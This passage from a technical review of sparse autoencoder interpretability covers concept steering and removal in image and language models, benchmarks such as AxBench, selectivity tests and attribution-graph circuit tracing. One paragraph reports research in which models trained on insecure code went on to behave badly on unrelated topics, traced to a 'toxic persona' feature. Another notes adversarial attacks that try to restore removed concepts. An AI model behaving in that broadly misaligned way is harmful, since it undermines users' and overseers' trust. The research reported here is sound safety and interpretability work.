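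Dahye Kim and Deepti Ghadiyaram's *Concept Steerers* (2025) changes features in the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors. Suppressing a concept there alters the request before it reaches the image network. Shabalin and colleagues describe the method's control as comparable to or better than that of other methods under adversarial attack. They also note that text encoder features are less likely to reveal the concepts that the image network uses. The network could still add a concept suppressed in the text encoder, such as the sea in a picture of a beach.

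Some researchers also test whether deliberately chosen inputs can bring a removed concept back. *SAeUron* reports that its method for removing concepts is robust to such attacks. This result covers only the attacks tested and does not show that the model has lost the concept. Because the weights are unchanged, the protection lasts only as long as the operator keeps the edit in place. The hierarchical method of Kong and others, covered in a later section, has also been applied to editing and removal.

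### What the edits establish about causes

These experiments support the claim that features affect the output. The researchers changed the features while keeping the prompt and starting noise fixed, so the edit must have caused the resulting change in the picture. The evidence is stronger for adding a property than for removing one. In RIEBench, features beat the alternatives on every kind of edit except deleting objects, and in FLUX.1, subtracting features removed only small details.

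The evidence for single features is even narrower. Xu and colleagues changed one feature at a time, and Tinaz and colleagues did the same in their style edits. But RIEBench transfers groups of features, and Yeung and colleagues steered with the full difference between two sets of feature values. A successful group edit does not show what each feature contributes. None of the edits, single or group, shows that the unedited model normally uses the features in the same way, especially when the edit has to be very strong.

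The experiments do not establish that one feature affects another inside the network. Surkov and colleagues suggest that the detail block of SDXL Turbo builds on what the composition and middle blocks have determined, which would require such effects. They call this a preliminary hypothesis and point to methods developed for language models that trace such connections. The prompt-switching experiment records changes in features, but it produces them by changing the prompt rather than another feature, so Yeung and colleagues say that the causal role of their features remains open.

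As with grey hair in the portrait example, the edits show only how a trained generator's output changes, so they are not evidence that one concept causes another in the world.

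## Steering language models and the effects on other concepts

In the best-known demonstration of steering with a sparse autoencoder, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on the chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Manipulating this feature produced a chatbot that always worked the bridge into its answers (Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). The method, called clamping, sets the feature to a fixed value at every token.

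The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a single example, so it doesn't show how well steering works for a concept chosen in advance, or whether it works better than telling the model to mention the bridge.

### Steering compared with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made this comparison for many concepts. The model receives an ordinary request, such as a question about where to go today, and the steering method tries to bring in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for responding to the request and for including the concept naturally. If the three ratings are $a$, $b$ and $c$, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

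$$\frac{3}{1/a+1/b+1/c}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. Steering therefore has to be strong enough to bring in the concept but weak enough to leave the answer readable and relevant.

*AxBench* used the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Prompting scored highest at steering, followed by finetuning, which trains the model further on responses that contain the concept. Wu and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering, or at detecting whether a text contains a concept. One of the best detection methods simply subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. After this and a similar negative result on detection, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

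Peng, Movva and colleagues offer simple explanations for both results. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy instruction. For detection, an autoencoder's reconstruction cannot contain more information about a text than the activation it reconstructs, and usually contains less.

### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. With better-chosen features, steering came close to LoRA, a common kind of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights, but was still worse than prompting. These results are more modest than the paper's full title, which claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

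The reply kept AxBench's scoring formula but changed several other things.

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 2 9B, tuned to follow instructions |
| Source of feature labels | Neuronpedia, a public site with automatic descriptions | Tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange |
| Steering strength | One value for all features | A separate value for each feature |
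| Dictionaries | Less sparse ones that already had labels | The sparsest available, with about ten active features per token |

To label the features, Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active. They predicted a tag, such as "baseball", whenever this share exceeded a threshold, and scored the predictions with a modified F1:

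$$F=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+w\,FP+FN},\qquad w=\frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

$TP$ is the number of correct detections, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a reference share, which Jørgensen and Hansen fixed at 0.001. Ordinary F1 has $w=1$. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss, and features that respond to many topics score badly. Jørgensen and Hansen dropped rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

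For each pair, Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 steering strengths, chose the best one on some requests, and scored it on others. On several forums, the features scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, so much of steering's remaining disadvantage must be in fluency or in responding to the request. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

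The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, not on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, perhaps because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have improved in the same way. AxBench tests how well each method can produce the concepts on a given list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start from a dictionary and keep the features that best match a tag. Their result therefore applies to topics that already have a good feature in the dictionary, and a particular concept that someone needs may not have one.

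In their further tests, denser dictionaries steered about as well as sparse ones, so sparsity was probably not the reason for the improvement. The features they had selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, which suggests that the choice of features accounts for part of the improvement. AxBench's poor result for sparse autoencoders is therefore partly due to how features were chosen.

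### Features that detect and features that produce

A feature that is active whenever a concept appears may do little to produce it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure these two roles separately. They first find a feature's highest-scoring tokens with the logit lens, which skips the model's remaining layers and converts the feature's direction into token scores. The feature's *input score* measures how well these tokens match the text on which the feature is active, and its *output score* measures how well they match the change in the model's text when the feature is steered.

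Features with high output scores steered Gemma 2 models much better than others did. Features with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. This makes sense because a language model processes each token to predict the next. A feature that is active on the word "Golden" may help the model predict "Gate", but raising it does not necessarily make the model write "golden" or mention gold. Labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature, so they mainly describe its input.

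The output score mattered less in Jørgensen and Hansen's tests. Steering was only modestly worse when they selected features without it, which surprised them because the rest of their selection uses only associations. The score may have mattered less because they matched features to the subject of a whole post. A feature that stays active throughout a post about baseball probably tracks the topic, which also influences the words that follow, whereas a feature for a single word may not.

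Choosing several features does not remove the problem if they are ranked poorly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best approach across several steering methods and tasks. Features whose directions resembled a linear probe's tended to steer about equally well. This suggests that when the dictionary splits a concept into several features, the selection should include the other pieces too.

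### Features for concepts and features for operations

A feature that strongly affects the output may not affect it in the same way each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain why using two terms from programming, "value" and "pointer". A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as the country a city is in. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever text is in the prompt, such as finding an earlier phrase and copying the word that followed it.

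To find pointer-like features in Gemma 2 2B, researchers gave the model four kinds of task: copying from random word sequences, looking up a label, applying rules about invented creatures, and translating words. They kept features that were active on at least 90% of the examples the model answered correctly and that recurred across differently worded prompts. They then ablated each selected set as a whole. In all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder type, this reduced accuracy more than ablating equally active features chosen at random. In one case, ablating nine features cut label-lookup accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating the random sets left it at 94% on average.

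These features clearly mattered, so Hoang and colleagues asked whether each had a consistent effect. They removed one feature at a time in up to 64 prompts and recorded the change in the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary. Let $v_i$ be the change in prompt $i$, rescaled to length 1. The average similarity between the changes in $n$ prompts is

$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne k} v_i\cdot v_k .$$

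If removing the feature always pushes the output in the same direction, $C$ is close to 1. If removing it lowers the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, the two changes are nearly perpendicular and $C$ is close to 0. Further tests checked for other patterns, such as changes confined to a few dimensions.

Of 239 selections of pointer-like features, only 80 had effects that fitted any category. The effects were diffuse or needed many dimensions in 74 of these, and had a single consistent direction in only three. For value-like features, Hoang and colleagues used a task about cities and their countries. Across three autoencoders, 10,632 features had enough data, and only 25 of them had effects with a single consistent direction. Between 14% and 36% of features, depending on the autoencoder, had effects that lay mostly in a few dimensions.

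This helps explain why adding a fixed direction can introduce a topic but is a poor way to control copying, where the right output changes with every prompt. The exact percentages matter less because they come from one layer of one model and depend on the chosen thresholds. In one case, the value-like features numbered 12,900, about a fifth of the ReLU dictionary, so many of them may have little to do with countries. Removing a feature is also a smaller change than the strong additions common in steering, and the effects of those additions may be more uniform.

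### Discovering concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results come from tasks where sparse autoencoders have no special advantage. Steering and detection start with a *known* concept, and anyone who can name a concept can write a prompt or collect examples of it. An autoencoder is more useful when the concept is *unknown*, meaning the researcher cannot say in advance which concept answers the question.

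In one example, researchers looked for properties of a news headline that predict how many readers it attracts. They turned each headline into a vector, trained an autoencoder on the vectors and picked the features that best predicted engagement. A language model then described what the headlines that activate each feature have in common, such as protest or surprise. This procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives tested, including asking a language model for ideas, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Other researchers have used features in a similar way to find differences between versions of a model. In one comparison, the larger version was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts.

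Imperfect features do less harm in this setting. Once a feature has led researchers to consider "protest", they can label the headlines for protest directly and check whether the pattern holds, without using the feature again. The check can still succeed if absorption made the feature miss some protest headlines, whereas such gaps directly impair steering and detection. But the check establishes only an association, and major events may both cause protests and attract readers.

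AI laboratories also use features to discover concepts. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that, after training on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. They compared feature values before and after this training and found a "toxic persona" feature. Steering it strongly affected the bad behaviour.

Peng, Movva and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders are useless for known concepts, and they mention removing concepts from image generators as a positive result. They also acknowledge that some researchers consider controlling known concepts the more important problem. For control, the effects of steering on other concepts matter, but most tests of steering consider one concept at a time.

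### A test with four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test in which they could measure the effects on other concepts. A set of grammar rules generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

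For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several types of autoencoder on the activations, including ReLU and TopK autoencoders, SpaDE, and the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between activations. They also tested public autoencoders trained on ordinary text. For comparison, they trained linear probes with the concept labels. Each probe identified its own concept almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the others, so the activations contained the concepts in a separable form.

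The researchers also controlled how often two concepts occurred together. They added sentences that were both positive and about science to some of the autoencoders' training sets, with correlations from 0 to 1. The two concepts were not correlated in the test sentences. A feature that combined science with positive sentiment would therefore do well on the training sentences and badly on the test.

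### Scores based on correlation

The first measure was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), with one score for each value of a concept, such as "past" or "fantasy". For each value, Mueller and colleagues picked the feature that correlated best with it on the training sentences, then measured the correlation again on the test sentences. Their version allows two concepts to share a feature, unlike the version described earlier.

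Probes scored highest, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. The scores of probes and SpaDE were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell. Sparse shift and TopK autoencoders did best among the methods without labels. The public autoencoders scored about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences, so a large enough body of ordinary text may be able to replace specially collected data.

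The sparse shift autoencoder kept its score even at a correlation of 1. Mueller and colleagues say its theory predicts this, but the theorem requires each concept to change separately in some pairs, which a truly complete correlation would prevent. A possible explanation, based on their description of the sampling, is that sentiment still varied freely outside science, so some positive sentences about other subjects probably remained.

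A low MCC can occur because one feature mixes two concepts or because one concept is spread over many features. To tell these cases apart, Mueller and colleagues used four measures from the DCI-ES framework. They first trained classifiers to predict each concept from all the features and recorded how important each feature was for each concept.

*Disentanglement* asks whether a feature matters for only one concept. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of feature $i$'s importance that belongs to concept $j$. With $K$ concepts, the score is

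$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}.$$

The sum is the negative of the entropy, a measure of how evenly the importance is spread. Suppose a feature's importance is split 0.9 and 0.1 over two concepts. Then

$$D=1+0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1=1-0.137-0.332=0.53.$$

A feature that matters for only one concept scores 1, and a feature that matters equally for all the concepts scores 0. The score falls quickly. In a test with two concepts, a 10% share for the second lowers it by almost half. The score also depends on how many concepts the test includes. If the test adds two more concepts and neither has a share, the same feature scores 0.77.

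*Completeness* applies the same formula in the other direction to measure whether one concept depends on only one feature. *Informativeness* is how accurately a classifier can predict the concepts from all the features together. *Explicitness* is high if a very simple classifier is enough for this prediction.

Every type of autoencoder scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, while the original neurons did not. Completeness was low for all of them. Most features therefore appeared to represent one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, which indicates widespread splitting. A classifier restricted to a few features usually improved little beyond about ten, but with the ReLU autoencoder it was still improving at 50.

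Before the steering tests, Mueller and colleagues predicted that if the correlations were a good guide, steering the best feature for a concept should not affect other concepts. They also expected that the effect on the concept itself might be weak, because other features represent the rest of it.

### What steering changed

For each concept value, they steered the feature most correlated with it by setting that feature to five times its largest value in the training data, keeping the reconstruction error in place. They then used a separate probe on the model's last layer to estimate how much the log-odds of every concept value had changed.

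Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in value $j$ after steering the feature for value $i$. The *selectivity* of the feature is

$$\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j|\Delta_{ij}|},$$

where the sum covers all values of the *other* concepts. The *independence* of a concept value has the same numerator, but divides by the total change in that value when the researchers steer the features for other concepts. Neither score has a maximum of 1, because the denominators leave out the intended effect.

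For example, suppose steering "positive" raises its own log-odds by 4 and shifts each of the eight values of voice, tense and domain by 1. The selectivity is then 4/8, or 0.5. The table gives the average scores for autoencoders trained on data with a weak (0.1) or strong (0.9) correlation between positive sentiment and science.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
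|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering raised the intended concept but often changed several others too. A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unintended changes add up to more than three times the intended one. Some features were much more selective than average. For instance, the sparse shift autoencoder's most selective feature on Pythia scored 1.29 at the higher correlation.

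The prediction was therefore wrong about what would fail. The features looked selective when Mueller and colleagues measured what activated them, but steering them did not have selective effects. A strong correlation between science and positive sentiment did not consistently make the results worse, so correlations in the autoencoder's training data are not enough to explain them.

The scores somewhat exaggerate the problem. The probe's probabilities for past and present tense must add up to 1, so an edit that raises one lowers the other, and the scores count both changes. Mueller and colleagues also measured selectivity only at five times a feature's usual maximum, and weaker steering might be more selective. A probe's estimate at the last layer is only a proxy for what the model writes, although sample outputs did change. After steering towards science, for example, Gemma continued "Once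 upon a time" with a story about a girl who had congenital heart disease.

The features in the first test may have detected concepts instead of producing them, as Arad and colleagues would warn. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen by their estimated effect on the probe. Steering these features changed the intended concept much more but was slightly less selective.

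### Effects that add up

The unintended changes might have come from features interfering with each other. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately, added their effects on a concept, and compared the total with the effect of steering both at once. If one feature raises the log-odds of "positive" by 2 and another by 0.5, steering both should raise them by 2.5. Mueller and colleagues call two features *disjoint* if their effects add in this way.

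Over five steering strengths, the predicted change explained 98% to 100% of the variation in the actual change, for every autoencoder and both models. Features can thus have separate, additive effects even when each affects several concepts. In the example, the feature that adds 0.5 to "positive" may be the one for science. Showing that two features do not interact therefore does not show that each controls only one concept.

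A feature can detect one concept perfectly and still affect another when it is used for steering. Suppose "positive" adds the direction $(1,0)$ to an activation and "science" adds $(0.6,0.8)$, with strengths $p$ and $s$, so that the activation is $p(1,0)+s(0.6,0.8)$. An encoder that projects it onto $(1,-0.75)$ gets exactly $p$, because the contributions from science cancel. The feature therefore responds only to positive sentiment and has a disentanglement score of 1. Steering, however, adds the *decoder* direction, $(1,0)$. If a later layer measures "science" by projecting onto $(0.6,0.8)$, its result rises by 0.6 for each unit of steering. If it projects onto $(0,1.25)$ instead, it gets exactly $s$, and steering doesn't change the result. Whether steering is selective thus depends on how the rest of the model uses the activation, which can't be determined from correlations with the feature's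 value.

### Side effects and downstream effects

If steering "old" in a portrait generator also produces grey hair, the grey hair may be a side effect or a downstream effect. A *side effect* is a fault in the edit, which directly alters the signal that later layers use to produce grey hair because the directions overlap or the feature mixes the two concepts. In a *downstream effect*, the edit changes only age, and the model then adds grey hair because it has learned that old people tend to have it. Although the images may look the same in both cases, a feature that isolates age better would remove a side effect but not a downstream effect. Only a downstream effect is evidence that age influences hair colour inside the model.

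The same ambiguity affects the four-concept test. Mueller and colleagues varied the labels independently in their test sentences, but Pythia and Gemma were trained on ordinary text, in which scientific writing probably uses the passive voice more than fantasy does. If steering "science" makes the passive more likely, the change may reflect a relation the model learned from scientific prose, yet the selectivity score counts it as a failure. The additivity test doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, since an effect that passes from science to voice would also be additive if the relation is roughly linear.

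One can distinguish side effects from downstream effects by blocking the path through the intended concept. In the portrait example, one steers "old" at one layer. Then, at a later layer but before the model has computed hair colour, one restores only the representation of age to its value from the unedited run. If the grey hair still appears, it was a side effect, because it did not depend on the model's representation of age. If it disappears, it was a downstream effect. The effect can also be a mixture of both. If steering raises a measure of grey hair by 0.9 normally and by 0.6 with the path blocked, then 0.6 is a side effect and, assuming the two parts add, 0.3 passes through age.

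The step that restores the age must not change the hair colour directly, or it will introduce the kind of side effect it is meant to detect. It must also cover every route by which the model carries the age forward, including other tokens or image positions and, in a diffusion model, later denoising steps. If one route stays open, a downstream effect will look like a side effect.

Two easier checks give weaker evidence. One can remove the overlap from the steering direction before using it. If "old" has the direction $(1,0)$ and later layers read grey hair along $(0.6,0.8)$, subtracting the shared part leaves

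$$(1,0)-0.6\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.64,-0.48),$$

which has no projection onto the grey-hair direction. If steering with this direction still makes the person look old and still produces grey hair, a downstream effect becomes more likely. But the check works only if one has found the direction that later layers actually use.

The other check is to change the prompt so that the person looks equally old, without mentioning hair. If steering produces much more grey hair than the prompt does at the same apparent age, the excess is probably a side effect. If the amounts are similar, a learned relation is more plausible, though the prompt may also have produced grey hair directly, because phrases such as "an elderly man" often accompany pictures of people with grey hair.

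## Tracing influence between features inside a network

The path-blocking test for grey hair works only if the experimenter already knows which feature to block. Thousands of features may be active on one input, so researchers first need to find the few that pass an effect along. The basic experiment is still to change an earlier feature, rerun the model on the same input and record how a later feature responds.

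### Estimating effects from gradients

Repeating this experiment for every pair of features would take too long, so researchers usually estimate the effects first. Let $u$ be the value of the upstream feature and $d$ the value of the downstream one. The gradient $\partial d/\partial u$ measures how fast $d$ changes when $u$ changes slightly, which gives

$$\Delta d\approx\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,\Delta u .$$

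If the gradient of $d$ with respect to $u$ is 0.4 and ablation takes $u$ from 3 to 0, the predicted change in $d$ is $0.4\times(-3)=-1.2$. Setting $u$ to zero and rerunning the model shows whether $d$ falls by about 1.2. Using gradients takes much less computation than ablating each feature separately, because one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives the gradient of $d$ with respect to every upstream feature.

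The estimate fails when the gradient changes between the old and new values of $u$. Suppose $d=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.4u-0.4)$. At $u=3$ the gradient is 0.4 and $d$ is 0.8, so ablating $u$ lowers $d$ by 0.8, not the predicted 1.2. At $u=0$ the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect of raising $u$ to 3 is also zero, although $d$ actually rises by 0.8.

A more compute-intensive estimate averages the gradient over several points between the two values. With ten points from 0 to 2.7, the gradient is 0.4 at six of them and zero at the rest, so the average is 0.24. The predicted effect of ablation is then −0.72, much closer to the true effect of −0.8.

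### Sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used such estimates to draw causal graphs of features in the small language model Pythia-70M. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. The researchers trained autoencoders on the outputs of both parts and on the vectors passed from layer to layer. Their graphs also include the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as nodes. Features and errors add up to the exact activation, so the graph initially omits nothing.

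Their main test was subject-verb agreement. The model reads one of two inputs that differ only in number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the researchers measure its preference for the plural verb:

$$m=\log P(\text{are})-\log P(\text{is}).$$

A feature's effect is the change in $m$ when its value on one input replaces its value on the other. The simple gradient estimate was accurate for most features but too low for those in the first MLP and the early layer-to-layer vectors. Marks and colleagues therefore used the ten-point average and kept the features with the largest estimated effects.

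To draw an arrow from $u$ to $d$, they estimated how much $u$ affects $m$ through its direct effect on $d$. Suppose the total gradient from $u$ to $d$ is 0.4. If $u$ also raises a third feature by 0.5 per unit, and that feature raises $d$ by 0.6 per unit, the indirect route accounts for $0.5\times0.6=0.3$, leaving a direct gradient of 0.1. If each unit of $d$ raises $m$ by 2, ablating $u$ from 3 to 0 changes $m$ through this direct effect by about $2\times0.1\times(-3)=-0.6$.

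The selected features form a circuit $C$. To test it, Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit to its average value and measured the circuit's *faithfulness*:

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's average score and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every node set to its average value. If these are 4 and 1 and the circuit scores 3.1, its faithfulness is 0.7.

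The tests covered four sentence types, including ones that separate the subject from its verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on new sentences, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes in the full model destroyed its performance, while it took hundreds of neurons to do the same.

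The comparison favours features because an error node is a whole vector, while a neuron is a single number. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and removing the errors in the layer-to-layer vectors severely disrupted the model. The faithfulness scores also leave out the first two layers, whose features mostly respond to particular words and so may not carry over to new sentences. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neuron circuits can be small too.

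Marks and colleagues inspected by hand a circuit for sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detected whether the main subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verbs. Others detected the end of the clause about the managers and carried the subject's grammatical number to that point. This plausibly explains how the model ignores "managers" when it chooses the next verb, but the circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

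Faithfulness also tests only whether the selected features are enough to produce the behaviour. It doesn't test the arrows between them, which remain gradient estimates.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

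The researchers found a circuit of 67 features that explained the classifier's answers. They inspected each feature and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, which is ideally 50%. The last column gives the accuracy for the lowest-scoring group.

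| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retraining on the same biased biographies worked almost as well as training on balanced ones. The neurons worked less well, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose them. Nobody had to label the unwanted cue in advance, but a person had to recognise it, which is easy for gender and may be hard for a subtler cue. The experiment is good evidence that these features affected the classifier's output, but it does not test the arrows between them.

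### Transcoders

In a circuit of ordinary sparse autoencoder features, an effect often passes through an MLP, whose nonlinearity makes the gradients vary. A transcoder replaces the MLP. It works like a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its units are also called features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version at Anthropic. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

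$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W^{k\to\ell}a^{k}.$$

Here $a^k$ lists the feature values at layer $k$, and $W^{k\to\ell}$ holds the directions they add at layer $\ell$. When the transcoder's predictions replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. (The test left out tokens that the original model got wrong or found very easy.)

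To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the transcoder's errors, so that the output matches the original model exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which fix how much each token takes from earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the activations. For that prompt, the input to each feature $t$ is then a plain sum over earlier nodes:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

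Each term is an arrow in the *attribution graph*. If two earlier features have values 2 and 1, and weights 0.5 and −0.3, their arrows contribute 1 and −0.3, for a total of 0.7. The target feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour.

### Tracing 36 + 59

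One of their graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model, completes "calc: 36+59=". Some features track the rough size of the two numbers and lead to a feature for sums near 92. Others track the final digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The two routes then combine to give 95.

To check this account, the researchers reversed the sign of a group of features in the original model, so that a value of 2 became −2. Reversing the features for the final 6 suppressed the final-digit route but left the rough-size route mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the final digit of $9+9$. Reversing the rough-size features instead suppressed the rough-size route and spared the final-digit route. These results are strong evidence that the two routes are at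 least partly separate.

The account does not predict every result. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should give the last digit of $6+6$ and an answer of 92, but the model's output was 91. The check is also coarse, because reversing a feature is a larger change than ablating it, and the edits covered groups of features that the researchers had assembled by hand. They say they typically try several layers for an edit and use the one with the largest effect.

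Broader tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are useful for choosing which arrows to test. They also made the same edits in both the original model and the simplified model used to build the graph. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each layer after that.

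### Limits of attribution graphs

Freezing attention hides part of the computation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because it attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the later one. On a multiple-choice question, it shows that the model copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how the model identified that option as correct. The intervention checks also keep attention fixed, so they cannot reveal what is missing.

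The other limits that Ameisen and colleagues describe come mostly from the features:

- The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. On one garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.
- The graphs show only active features. Haiku has features for "can't answer" that familiar names suppress, and a graph omits them when the suppression succeeds, unless someone adds them.
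- Features can be too specific. On twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve, so circuits for similar prompts may share few nodes.
- The transcoder learns to imitate the MLPs' outputs and may do so by a different route. In one example, the cross-layer version replaced a long chain of Copenhagen features with features in the first layer, and would hide such a chain if the original model used one.

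Anthropic has since released an open-source library, developed by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, for building these graphs. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. Goodfire applied the method to prompts that give the year something began and ask for the year it ended.

The basic experiment would also work in a diffusion model. Surkov and colleagues suggested that the detail block of SDXL Turbo builds on the composition block. To test this, one could change a composition feature and record the detail features later in the same denoising step. Tracing the effect into the next step is harder, because the effect passes through the partly denoised image, where the contributions of all the features are mixed. The skip connections add further routes, which one would have to hold fixed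 before concluding that one feature directly affects another.

### Co-occurrence graphs and mechanism graphs

An attribution graph describes one prompt. The fixed weights between transcoder features can provide a map that covers many prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found that some of these weights are large even though the features they connect are never active together. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together made the map easier to read. However, some tiny weights then ranked among the strongest because their features often occurred together.

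In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) keep the two kinds of information in separate graphs. They ran a biology textbook through a Gemma model and looked for Gemma Scope features that were more typical of that book than of history and geology textbooks. An automated judge then removed features that did not represent a visible biological concept. The remaining features supplied the nodes for both graphs.

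The *co-occurrence graph* joins features that are active in the same sentences. If $C_{ab}$ is the number of sentences in which $a$ and $b$ are both active, and $C_{aa}$ and $C_{bb}$ are the numbers for each feature alone, the weight is

$$J_{ab}=\frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa}+C_{bb}-C_{ab}} .$$

If one feature is active in 40 sentences, the other in 50 and both in 30, the weight is $30/(40+50-30)=0.5$. The formula gives the same weight whichever feature comes first, so the graph's edges have no direction.

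The *mechanism graph* has arrows from features in layer 20 to features in layer 21. Winnicki and colleagues use a transcoder between the two layers and score each possible route through one of its units. For source feature $a$, transcoder unit $k$ and target feature $b$, the score at one token is

$$g_a\,A_{ak}\,t_k\,G_{bk}\,g_b .$$

The terms $g_a$ and $g_b$ are each 1 if the corresponding feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $t_k$ is the unit's value. $A_{ak}$ measures how well the source's direction matches the unit's input weights, and $G_{bk}$ measures how well the unit's output matches the target's input weights. With both features active, $A_{ak}=0.5$, $t_k=2$ and $G_{bk}=0.3$, the score is $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.3 = 0.3$. The arrow's weight for a sentence is the sum of these scores over units and tokens.

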